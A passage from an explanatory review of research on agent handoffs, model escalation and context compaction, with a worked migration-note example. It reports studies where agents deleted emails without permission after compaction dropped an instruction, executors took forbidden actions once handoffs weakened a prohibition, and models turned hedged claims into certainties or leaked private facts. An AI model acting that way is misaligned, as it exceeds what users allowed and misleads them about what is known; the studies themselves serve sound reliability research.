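Results differed for web search. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, Sol recovered 96% of the quality gap after inheriting Luna's full record. But this handoff cost more than using Sol alone, and more than abandoning Luna's search and starting again. The inherited findings saved Sol only about three of its 33 steps. A downshift recovered 57% of the gap and kept 77% of the savings.

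So a weak model's record does not always make a strong model perform worse. This may be because a search record consists largely of facts that remain useful whoever found them, and a conversation contains the user's requirements, while a coding record is full of hypotheses and half-finished repairs. These tests used no other form of history, so they can't show whether a summary would have worked better.

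### Handoffs across developers

Amazon's pairs stay within one model family, while *AgentBaton* pairs models from different developers, matching Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that can run on a local computer, with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tests them on DeepSWE, which has 113 long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which covers varied work on the command line. The receiver again inherits the sender's files. The harness either puts the earlier conversation directly into the receiver's context or writes it to a log file with one entry per turn. In the second case, the receiver gets the file's location, an explanation of its format and advice to read the last entries first, and it can search the rest with ordinary commands.

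Unlike a summary, a log file discards nothing in advance. The receiver finds only what it searches for, but it can return to the log when a question comes up. The table shows accuracy and average cost in dollars on DeepSWE when the handoff comes 30% of the way through the sender's run. Qwen alone solves 29.2% of the tasks, and the study counts its use as free.

| Handoff | History in context | Log file | Strong model alone |
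|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to GLM | 51.3%, 4.04 | 62.8%, 2.93 | 61.1%, 3.16 |
| Qwen to Kimi | 47.8%, 7.77 | 62.0%, 4.45 | 73.5%, 4.73 |
| Qwen to Sol | 73.5%, 6.20 | 70.8%, 5.00 | 68.1%, 5.32 |
| GLM to Qwen | 61.1%, 0.56 | 54.9%, 0.56 | 61.1%, 3.16 |
| Kimi to Qwen | 69.9%, 1.11 | 56.6%, 1.11 | 73.5%, 4.73 |
| Sol to Qwen | 54.9%, 1.25 | 56.6%, 1.25 | 68.1%, 5.32 |

Across both benchmarks, including a second switch point at 75%, the log file gave higher accuracy in 10 of 12 escalations and lower cost in 11. In downshifts from GLM and Kimi, keeping the history in the context did better in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. But in downshifts from Sol, the log file did better in three of four, perhaps because Sol's hidden reasoning makes its visible history less useful to read in full.

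This agrees with Ganz and colleagues' finding that a strong receiver does better with less of a weak sender's record in its context, and a weak receiver does better with more of a strong sender's. Both studies used the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, but different benchmarks and mostly different models. Neither compared a log file with a summary or with files only, so the best choice for an escalation is still unknown.

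Escalation across developers can also work well when the receiver gets a better description of the task. Deng and colleagues tested handoffs from cheap to strong models in five simulated environments, such as customer service for a shop and an airline. With GPT-5.4-mini as sender and GPT-5.5 as receiver, simply letting the strong model take over gave an average score of 58.9%. Adding a fixed list of what had been done and what remained raised the score to 62.1%. The full method also requires the receiver to submit its whole plan, which software checks against the list before the receiver may change anything. This method scored 70.8%, about the same as GPT-5.5 doing every task alone, at roughly a third of the cost.

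When Luna handed over to Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash under the full method, the average score was within half a point of the strong model's own, at 26% of the strong model's cost for Sonnet and 44% for Gemini. When Haiku handed over to Sol, the average was five points below Sol's own. These averages include tasks that the cheap model finished without help, so they look better than Amazon's figures, which count only tasks with a handoff.

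### Recognising the right moment

To find out what makes a downshift succeed, *AgentBaton* looked at tasks that Qwen failed after one switch point and solved after the next. One task was to fit peaks in spectrometer measurements. At 30% of the run, Sol had looked at the data but not yet understood the scale of the horizontal axis. When Qwen took over at that point, it fitted the peaks on the wrong scale and failed. By 45%, Sol had worked out and checked the conversion, and when Qwen took over then, it solved the task.

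They derive three signs from such cases that work is ready for a weaker model: a substantial version of the product exists, a real test or inspection has given feedback on it, and the remaining work is local, such as a repair or a final check. The feedback can be negative. In another case, GLM's compression program was still incorrect, but GLM had traced the fault to a specific part, and Qwen could rewrite the program from there.

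Asking the strong model to watch for these signs did not work reliably. In 113 tasks, Kimi never handed over, GLM did so six times, and Sol did so every time but saved only 30% of its usual cost. The researchers therefore trained a separate small model to read the run after each turn and trigger the handoff. It cut costs by an average of 65.9% across 11 pairs of models and both benchmarks. This average counts Qwen as free, but the ten results with Luna, a paid receiver, still average 64%.

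The effect on accuracy is less certain. Accuracy rose, or fell by less than 5% of its original value, in 12 of the 22 combinations, and it fell by more in the other ten. Some of the apparent gains may be chance. Opus 5 followed by Luna solved 76.1% of the DeepSWE tasks, against 67.3% for Opus 5 alone, but the same paper gives two scores for GLM-5.3 alone at maximum effort, 61.1% and 69.0%, which differ by nearly as much.

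Timing an escalation is harder, since trouble can mean that the strong model should step in or that no model in the pair can do the task. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-Switch*, estimate the two possibilities separately. Their handoff score at step $t$ is

$$q(t)=\pi(x)\,F(R(t)\mid x)$$

where $x$ describes the task and $\pi(x)$ is the estimated chance that the strong model would solve it from the start. $R(t)$ adds up signs of trouble so far, such as repeated actions or stalled progress, and $F$ is the estimated probability that this total has passed the level at which a handoff is worthwhile. The system hands over once $q(t)$ passes a threshold that the developer sets to suit the budget. If the strong model has only a 30% chance, the score can never exceed 0.3, however badly the run goes.

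In a simulation, this rule solved 73.5% of tasks. Choosing a model before the task started solved 62.4% at the same cost, and deciding once at a fixed point solved 66.1%. On two benchmarks with real agents, the rule had the highest success rate of the learned rules that Lei and Huang compared.

*SWE-Router* (2026) starts from the related idea that a weak model's first turns reveal the file structure, the errors and the amount of searching a task needs, none of which appears in the issue text. Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding such early signs improved the ranking of runs across issues only a little, from 0.57 to 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a hint about difficulty is more useful for escalating to another model than for restarting with the same one, because the next model may find the issue easier.

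### A gap in ability or a difference in training

Switching models in these experiments changes both ability and training. Haiku and Opus differ in both. Qwen and Kimi come from different developers, and one is much stronger than the other. When a receiver does badly with the full record, the cause could be the record's mistakes, its length, or a way of working that the receiver's training did not prepare it for. Neither Ganz and colleagues nor *AgentBaton* can separate these causes.

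Some of the results suggest that differences in training are not the main cause. Opus's record is as foreign to Haiku as Haiku's is to Opus, yet it helps Haiku. The runs that Wang and colleagues restarted with the same model did better without their old history, so a record can hurt performance even when training doesn't differ. On DeepSWE, Luna showed no visible advantage when it took over from Sol, a model in its own family. It solved 67.3% of tasks after Sol and between 66.4% and 77.0% after models from four other developers.

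None of this rules out harm from different training, since good content in a strong model's record could outweigh it. Sol's hidden reasoning also makes the comparison within Luna's family harder to interpret. A cleaner test would give the same record to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it and to an equally able model from another developer.

### A procedure for the decision

1. Measure both models alone on a sample of the work. A handoff may be unnecessary. Opus alone was cheaper and more accurate than every Claude escalation on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, Luna alone solved 82.2% of tasks for seven cents each. In three of five pairs, having a stronger model do the first part cost 33 to 62 cents and gave no better result.

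2. Find out what the agent has already done that it cannot undo. If it has paid, sent or deleted something, rule out a restart and give the receiver a list of what is done and what is owed. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the list alone added three points and cut the cost by about a third. It can have gaps, since an audit found that it missed 6 of 68 changes still owed, so someone should also check the final state.

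3. Don't restart the same model just because its first steps look poor. The evidence is broad, with four combinations of model and harness, but it covers only coding and restarts that keep nothing. If a monitor flags a run later on, a fresh run with optional access to the old edits is worth trying. With a more cautious monitor than in the Qwen result above, Wang and colleagues gained three to four points on three models, for 21% to 37% more tokens.

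4. If a weak coding model is struggling and the job can safely start again, restart with the strong model on the original files. This had a higher pass rate than every form of escalation in both of Amazon's pairs. The figures combine separate runs, but the strong model would have had nothing from the abandoned attempt to mislead it. Decide early, because each further step by the weak model adds to the bill.

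5. If the strong model has to take over unfinished code, keep the weak model's full record out of its context. Pass the files with a summary when cost matters most, or the files alone when quality does, and consider adding a log file. Two studies support leaving out the record. Keep it when it holds a user's requirements or the results of a search, although the evidence for that exception is thinner.

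6. Downshift once a tested version exists and the remaining work is local, and give the weak model the strong model's full record. If the strong model hides its reasoning, try a log file as well. Use a separate check to choose the moment, since the models in *AgentBaton* were unreliable at choosing it themselves.

7. Change models once. The single handoff in *AgentBaton* cost 47% to 87% less than MTRouter, a method that can choose a different model at every turn, and was at least as accurate in all four comparisons. The researchers were testing their own method against a rival's, so this step has the weakest support.

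## Writing a summary that a successor can work from

A handoff note can lack a fact because the sender knew it and left it out, or because the sender never worked it out. On real tasks it is hard to tell which, because nobody has a list of what the sender knew. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu) builds 56 small worlds whose rules form such a list, and measures how much of what an agent learns about them reaches its successors.

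### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

Each world is a text program. The agent reads a screen, replies with a few short actions and reads the resulting screen. One attempt, which Liu calls a life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks certain rules. The agent doesn't know the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress. In one world the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match what two of the lamps indicate and the agent has made one further move first. The screen doesn't explain these rules, so the agent has to infer them from how the lamps react and from what it did just before a life ended.

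Liu also wrote a note for each world that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. With this note, each of the six models averages at least 4.61 marks out of 5. With no information, none averages more than 2.21. Low scores therefore reflect missing knowledge more than clumsy play, and a short note can supply that knowledge. The starting situation changes with every life, so a memorised route doesn't help a successor.

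Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row.

| Sequence | Who plays the next life | What that agent has | What the writer of the note has read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The same agent | Its whole history | No note |
| Record relay | A fresh agent | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Compaction relay | A fresh agent | A note of 300 characters | The record of every life so far |
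| Relay | A fresh agent | A note of 300 characters | The previous note and one life |

Relay is the ordinary chain of handoff notes. If $M$, $F$, $C$ and $R$ are the average scores of the four sequences, in the order of the table, over lives five to eight, the handoff loss is

$$M-R=(M-F)+(F-C)+(C-R)$$

Each row of the table changes one thing from the row above. $M-F$ is the loss from changing the agent, $F-C$ is the loss from compressing the record once, and $C-R$ is the loss from compressing repeatedly, with each note based on the one before.

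All six models did worse in the relay than with memory. Of the memory agent's gain over an uninformed agent, gpt-6-astra lost 19% in the relay, gpt-6.1-sol lost 26%, and the other four lost up to 48%. After eight lives, the chains did as well as a single agent did after 2.5 to 4.1 lives.

Liu ran all four sequences only on the ten worlds where a model's loss was largest, for three of the models. The table shows the parts of the loss in marks.

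| Part of the loss | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-astra | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Whole handoff loss | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra, without making the note longer. For gpt-5.6-terra, a weaker model, it recovered 40%.

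These percentages probably overstate the benefit. Worlds with the largest measured loss will include some where the relay did badly by chance, and a new set of runs would do better there whatever the writer had read. On all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol regained 0.39 marks (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 lost, or 61%. The total loss used for the 82% figure is also smaller because fresh copies of gpt-6-astra that received the record outscored the original agent. Measured against those fresh copies, repeated compression accounts for 60% of the loss.

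Liu concludes that changing the agent causes no loss, but every chain consisted of copies of one model. The result shows that a fresh copy can pick up the work from a record other copies produced. The experiment did not test whether a model from another developer could do the same. The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu has not published the code, so others cannot yet rerun the experiment.

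### What the notes lacked

Another model compared each note with the list of rules. Notes by gpt-6.1-sol had 30% of the rules right after the first life and 50% by the fifth, and then stopped improving. A correct rule stayed correct in the next note 89% of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Liu takes this to mean that chains preserve conclusions well but rarely reach new ones. But at that rate, fewer than half of the correct rules in the first note would survive to the eighth if losses were independent and no lost rule was relearned.

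According to Liu, a rule that takes several lives to recognise starts out as scattered observations. The writer doesn't know that they matter and leaves them out, so the next agent cannot compare them with its own. The loss was only 0.03 marks in worlds that gpt-6.1-sol, given its full history, solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks in those it solved after the fourth life or not at all. *KVMem* (2026) describes the same difficulty in summaries generally, where the writer must choose what to keep before anyone knows the later questions.

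Better instructions made little difference. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 with a plain request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83, slightly above the 3.47 for a 300-character note based on the full record. Doubling that limit added nothing. A longer note has room for observations that the writer can't yet explain.

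A developer can therefore store the record outside the context window and give it to whoever writes the next summary. If that is impossible, a longer note is the next best option. Neither guarantees a usable note, since several of Liu's notes contained every rule and still failed until Liu reworded them.

### Rewriting a text that is already complete

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested repeated rewriting on a task with nothing to discover. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, they had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, the original news item was about a fine for a lorry driver whose load had wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 100, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

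Some chains mixed models from different developers, choosing Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B at random for each translation. The researchers scored how fast each chain lost facts, with higher scores meaning faster loss. Through Thai, the mixed chain scored 0.035, compared with 0.018 for Llama alone and 0.038 for Mistral alone. Through French, the mixed chain and Mistral alone both scored 0.007, while Llama alone scored 0.004. These results look more like the effect of including a weaker model than a penalty for mixing. But when the models rephrased 30 English texts, mixed chains drifted further from the original than any single model did, which is some evidence of a penalty for mixing.

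A strict prompt and a low sampling temperature, which makes the output less varied, both reduced the damage. Liu's instructions to note writers helped far less, probably because a translator can see the whole text and follow an instruction to preserve its meaning. A note writer can't include a rule it hasn't worked out, whatever its instructions. Liu's experiment also compares rewriting the last version with going back to the source, a comparison the translation chains lack, and it measures what readers can do with the text as well as how much the text has changed.

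### Compaction in working agents

Compaction can turn one agent's run into a chain of summaries. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), summarising is the default compaction method in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of sessions with Claude and Codex coding agents, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex warns users after compaction that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

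Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how often side constraints survive compaction. Side constraints are a user's instructions about how to do the work, such as showing a draft before sending an email. The researchers inserted one constraint into a long record, had a model or program compact it, and checked whether the constraint remained. On average, 17% survived. In an experiment with a simulated inbox, an agent that had waited for permission before compaction deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards because the instruction had been lost.

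The better summarisers kept about 90% of constraints from tool-use records of 10,000 tokens, but at most 38% from records of 100,000 tokens, even with the most emphatic wording. A mismatch between models cannot fully explain these losses, because gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of constraints when it summarised research records it had produced itself.

The successful remedy was to list the constraints separately from the summary. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into the list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of record. Telling the summariser to look for constraints also helped, but its summaries of chat records still kept fewer than 40%.

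*CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compacts an agent's context without paraphrasing it. The software keeps the system prompt, the task and the latest turns in full. From the older turns it keeps the first 300 characters of the agent's reasoning, any tool result no longer than 500 characters, and a short form of each tool call, so that the agent can repeat a call if it needs the result again. The next compaction discards these excerpts and makes new ones from the turns added since, so the software never compacts its own output.

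One argument against summaries is that a mostly correct one gives the agent no reason to reopen the file it describes, so small errors remain. Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of Terminal-Bench tasks with its full context. With the context limited to 16,000 tokens, it solved 61.4% with excerpts and 55.5% with summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, two other models scored only one to two points higher with excerpts than with summaries.

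Liu's writer rereads everything and this software discards old material, yet both did better than repeated summaries, probably because their tasks differ. A coding agent can often recover what compaction removed by opening the file again, whereas in Liu's worlds nothing outside the record preserved what earlier agents had seen. A conversation with a client resembles Liu's worlds in this respect. Even when recovery is possible, an agent may not notice that it has to look. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) found that agents editing a repository made things up when a fact they needed, such as a migration rule, was missing. A task can also fail after compaction for other reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a tool may have timed out or the agent may have ignored evidence it still had.

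### Notes for interrupted coding work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested notes on tasks closer to ordinary work. They had Qwen3.6-27B start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at up to three points: after its first change to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. This produced 181 handoffs. A receiver then continued from the same files, with one of four kinds of history. The receivers were another copy of Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2 24B.

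The table shows the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, meaning model actions and tool results, that the receiver needed.

| History passed on | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full record | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Note with fixed fields | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

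A note of either kind cut the receiver's work by 20% to 46%. The effect on the share of tasks solved was less certain, and only Devstral's gain was statistically significant. The full record produced a significant gain for all three receivers, but it made the first prompt almost nine times as long as a note did. The counts leave out the work of writing the notes. They also include 61 handoffs where Qwen had already solved the task and the receiver only had to leave the solution intact.

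The full record worked well in KC and Budathoki's study but held a strong receiver back in the escalations that Ganz and colleagues studied. The results may differ because KC and Budathoki's models are all of similar size, so no receiver inherited the work of a much weaker sender.

The files alone were least adequate when the handoff followed a failed test. Receivers without any history then needed 63 to 191 events, because the code shows what the sender changed but not which test had failed or why the sender reacted as it did. Devstral solved 38.7% of these tasks with the full record and 19.4% with the files alone.

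In the note with fixed fields, software used the logs to fill in the changed files, the last test command, its result and whether the task still needed work. The model wrote the rest, covering its understanding of the problem, the work done, the evidence, the errors, what was still uncertain, what the receiver might have to undo and what to do next. Agents that received this note solved about as many tasks as those that received a free-form summary, but fixed fields let a person or program see at once if something has been left blank.

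In individual cases, success could depend on a single clue. The receiver solved one task only with the fixed fields, which named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the sender's fix. In another, the fixed fields left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the receiver failed, though it solved the task with either the full record or the free summary. KC and Budathoki also saw receivers trust a mistaken interpretation in the note and continue with the wrong approach, even though every prompt included an instruction to treat the history as evidence and verify it.

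### Action, state and result

In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested shorter messages between agents that work on a question together. They used Qwen3 models of three sizes, either in a pair of agents that each held half the evidence or in a pipeline of planner, critic, refiner and solver. The agents passed on either their full output, a more concise output, only the conclusion, a brief summary, or only the product, such as a plan.

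No choice was best in every setting. Brief summaries did well in some tests with the smallest model but did worse than simpler methods with larger ones. Passing only conclusions worked fairly well in the pipeline, where each agent knows from the fixed order what to do with them. It worked much worse between the two agents with split evidence, who also needed to know what the other had seen and what was still missing.

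Huang and colleagues propose messages with three fields. The action field contains what the sender did or what the receiver should do next, the state field contains the evidence behind it, and the result field contains the output. On a set of questions that require two sources, the smallest model scored 69.9 out of 100 with all three fields. Leaving out the action lowered the score to 64.9, and leaving out the state lowered it to 65.2. With only the result, the score fell to 64.3, and the agents used 13% more tokens even though the messages were shorter.

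The evidence that this format is better than a brief summary is indirect. The paired agents had up to eight turns in the tests of summaries and up to four in the tests of the new format, so the scores are not comparable. In two coding harnesses, the format replaced the agent's own earlier prose. The number of tasks solved out of 500 rose from 97 to 115 in OpenHands and fell from 128 to 121 in SWE-agent, where the format halved the input tokens. The format can also remove too much. In the researchers' sample message, the sender was "not fully certain" of a date, but the date appears without that doubt in the reformatted version.

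### The migration note, rewritten

Agent A's original note to Agent B read:

> The invoices have been copied to the new table, and the row count confirmed complete. The remaining steps are to copy the payments table, switch the app over, drop the old invoices table after sign-off, and then fix tickets 207 (priority 5) and 212 (priority 1).

A better note is about three times as long. The times, months and file names are invented, like the rest of the example.

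> I copied the invoices to the new table, but I haven't copied the payments yet, and the app still uses the old tables. Row counts match for March, July and November. I haven't counted the other nine months; the query is in count_rows.sql. Copying all the invoices in one pass failed because the database cut the connection at 02:10, but batches of 5,000 rows went through. The old invoices table must not be dropped until the finance department signs off, which it had not done by 09:30 on 3 June. The next steps, in order, are to count the other nine months, copy the payments in batches, switch the app over, fix ticket 207 (customers get duplicate bills, priority 5) and fix ticket 212 (misspelt heading, priority 1). This client uses 5 for most urgent and 1 for least. The user's request is in request.md, and agent_a.log records everything done so far. The next agent should check this note against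 the database before relying on it.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The months that A counted replace "confirmed complete" | B can see that the check was partial and finish it before switching the app over. |
| The failed attempt appears, with the method that worked | The new table looks the same however A filled it, so B could not learn this from the database. |
| The note names the finance department | "After sign-off" allowed B to accept the engineering lead's approval. |
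| The sign-off status has a time | Finance may have signed off since, and B knows to ask. |
| The note explains the priority scale and describes each ticket | The numbers alone fit either scale. The descriptions let B notice if the order looks wrong. |
| Each check or failure comes with its evidence | In the tests by Huang and colleagues, results without the evidence behind them led to worse answers. |
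| The note gives the location of the request, the query and the log | B can look up what A left out, and repeat the count without writing a new query. |

The headings matter less than what is under them, since fixed fields did no better than free text in KC and Budathoki's tests. Software could fill in some of the note from A's log, including the row counts and the time the connection dropped.

A should include that time even though it drew no conclusion from it. Suppose the database cuts long connections whenever the nightly backup starts, at 02:10. A saw one break and attributed it to the size of the copy. If B loses a connection at 02:10 the next night, it can compare the two times and find the real cause. If B later hands the work to a third agent, it should write its note from both logs, because A's note contains only what A thought was important.

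## Keeping requirements, prohibitions and doubts intact

In the rewritten migration note, Agent A forbids B to drop the old invoices table before the finance department signs off, and says that it has not counted nine of the months. If B later compacts its context or passes the work to a third agent, the references to the table and the months will probably be kept, but "must not" and "haven't counted" are more likely to be lost. Words like these show whether a statement is an order or a suggestion, whether it is a fact or a guess, and who may see it.

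The words that mark a statement's status, such as a condition or a doubt, are easy to lose because the sentence usually reads well without them. If a summary shortens "drop the old invoices table after sign-off" to "drop after sign-off", the reader will ask what to drop. If it leaves out "after sign-off" instead, the reader has a clear instruction and no reason to ask anything. Similarly, removing "probably" from "the copy is probably complete" makes the claim stronger.

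### What short summaries leave out

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares how well restrictions and ordinary facts survive a handoff. Each of its 36 scenarios, from fields such as scheduling, human resources and customer support, mixes facts that the next agent needs with private information and phrases that limit how that information may be used, such as "for the coordinator only". The scenarios cover four routes from one agent to the next: a written summary, a transcript forwarded to a summariser, a shared memory, and a report for the final audience. The prompts ranged from free text to a schema with typed fields, and two more set hard limits of 40 and 25 words.

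Another model scored each item from 1 (survived word for word) to 0 (gone). Without a hard word limit, the limiting phrases averaged 0.95 with GPT-5-mini and 0.88 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. At 25 words, those averages fell to 0.69 and 0.58, while the facts stayed at 0.97 or above. At that limit, 25% to 39% of the limiting phrases disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the facts did.

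Scores varied widely by type of phrase. At 25 words, GPT-5-mini scored 0.87 on instructions not to disclose something and 0.81 on limits to the audience, but only 0.48 on hedges such as "not confirmed" and 0.29 on remarks about whose information it was. DeepSeek scored 0.38 on hedges and 0.08 on ownership remarks. The scenarios contain only 14 hedges and 10 ownership remarks, so the scores for both are rough.

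The scores without a hard length limit overstate how well the models do, because most of the handoffs were longer than the original conversations, which average 29 words. The researchers also tested 493 agent traces from PrivacyLens, a dataset built by others. Free-text summaries of these traces were a little over half as long as the originals and scored 0.47 on restrictions and 0.99 on facts.

To test whether models treat facts as substance and restrictions as framing, the researchers relabelled the same phrases from "context" to "instructions". Survival changed by about 0.07 at most, sometimes up and sometimes down, so the cause of the loss remains open. A sender also can't count on a later agent to restore a lost restriction. The model added a restriction in three of the 40 handoffs about private facts that arrived without one.

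### How a guess becomes a fact

Models can weaken hedges even when nobody asks them to shorten a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for a newspaper or a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain.

Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and of 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the image showed, and Qwen3 8B reported it as the explanation. Rewriting in newspaper style changed the certainty more often, and two models changed it in about 75% of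 the findings.

The damage to the medical sentences grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewriting. Prompts that asked models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Always choosing the most likely next token increased the inflation of certainty, whereas a low sampling temperature had slowed the loss of facts in the translation chains of Mohamed and colleagues. A developer who lowers the temperature to protect facts may therefore lose more hedges.

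People disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact percentages. The judging model matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator did, though. The experiment involved no agents, but A made the same kind of change when it turned a sample of months into "confirmed complete".

### How a prohibition becomes a caveat

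A restriction can also lose its force even when the handoff still mentions it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of an agent that has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

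The experiment separates these stages. A reviewer agent examines an office task with all the policies in view and identifies an unresolved condition that forbids some action. A generator then writes the handoff, and an executor, which sees the handoff and the goal but not the policies, picks an action from a list. In all 1,296 episodes of the main comparison, the reviewer had found the problem, so any later failure comes from the handoff or from how the executor used it. Each kind of handoff has a control that uses the same tasks and models but gives the restriction directly to the executor.

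The first column of figures gives the share of handoffs that still made the action depend on resolving the condition. The second gives the share of episodes in which the executor chose a forbidden action.

| How the restriction travelled | Restriction preserved | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly (all controls) | 100% | 0% |
| Shortened, with its fields kept | 72.2% | 0% |
| Summary dealing with ownership of the approval | 65.8% | 30.8% |
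| Fitted to a deadline | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Presented as the team's consensus | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Set beside a similar case approved earlier | 61.7% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described as low risk | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for a later agent to settle | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several steps | 2.8% | 31.9% |

Leaving the approval to a later agent did the most harm, because it replaces a named person's duty with a check that anyone might make. Agents often write sentences like "the next agent should confirm approval" because they sound responsible.

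The two columns do not rise and fall together, partly because the test for preservation is strict. To pass, most handoffs must keep the missing condition and a safe alternative as well as the stop itself, so a handoff can fail the test and still stop the executor. A separate auditing model found less damage in some rows. For handoffs fitted into a plan, it reported a loss in 35%, compared with 65% weakened by the main score.

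These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. In most conditions, the researchers deliberately put pressure on the generator, and the executor was instructed to stop for an explicit prohibition but not for a caveat. A smaller comparison is closer to normal practice. With one light summary, 25% of the restrictions weakened and the executor chose no forbidden actions. With two rounds of summarising, all the restrictions weakened and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54% of episodes. Both rounds took place inside a single model response, so this comparison is also a simulation.

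Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning chose one in an average of 58% of episodes.

### Repairing the note or warning the reader

Sun and colleagues then replayed 64 damaged handoffs with repairs. Without repair, these handoffs led to a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The full repair restored the facts that the action is stopped, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the executor may do instead. With it, no run led to a forbidden action, and the executor recognised the restriction in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%.

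The explicit stop accounted for most of this effect. In a parallel test with newly written handoffs, adding only the stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. An executor can read "approval is missing" as information rather than as an instruction to stop. The other fields matter once the work has to continue, because an agent that knows only that it must stop doesn't know whom to ask. The experiment ended at the first action, so it did not measure how the other fields affect later work.

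Prompting the executor to check for visible authorisation worked almost as well. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, though the handoffs were as damaged as before. This is a useful second defence, but it protects only one decision. If the executor passes the same note to another agent that lacks such a prompt, that agent may take a forbidden action.

### Explicit wording and fixed formats

A restriction that survives a handoff may still be too vague to work. In *Facts Without Rules*, the researchers gave receiving agents a private fact with different rules attached and counted how often it appeared in a text for the wrong audience. With no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 44 of 48 cases. "Use discretion" reduced this only to 35, while "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6 and a direct order to 2. DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B showed the same sharp drop between general caution and a polite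 request about disclosure. Polite wording weakened the rule only slightly, as long as the rule mentioned the action to avoid. A detector that also caught paraphrases found more leaks, but the sharp drop came at the same point.

A handoff with an explicit rule was also safer than the full conversation. GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 20 of 48 cases when it read the full transcript, restrictions included, and in 2 of 48 when it worked from such a handoff. No leak occurred in the 48 cases where the handoff omitted the private fact, so if the receiver doesn't need a secret, it is better to leave it out than to rely on a rule.

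The effect of format was less consistent. The table shows how well restrictions were preserved under the five main prompts, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Form of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B | PrivacyLens traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Short free text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Free text, with a request to keep restrictions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
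| Template with separate sections | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Schema with typed fields | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A simple template was the best or nearly the best handoff format in every column, and it always did better than the typed schema. The template's handoffs were only slightly longer than free text on the PrivacyLens traces, so extra length can't explain much of the gain. A heading for restrictions probably reminds the writer to list them. This explanation fits the success of the separate constraint list in *Lost in Context Compaction*.

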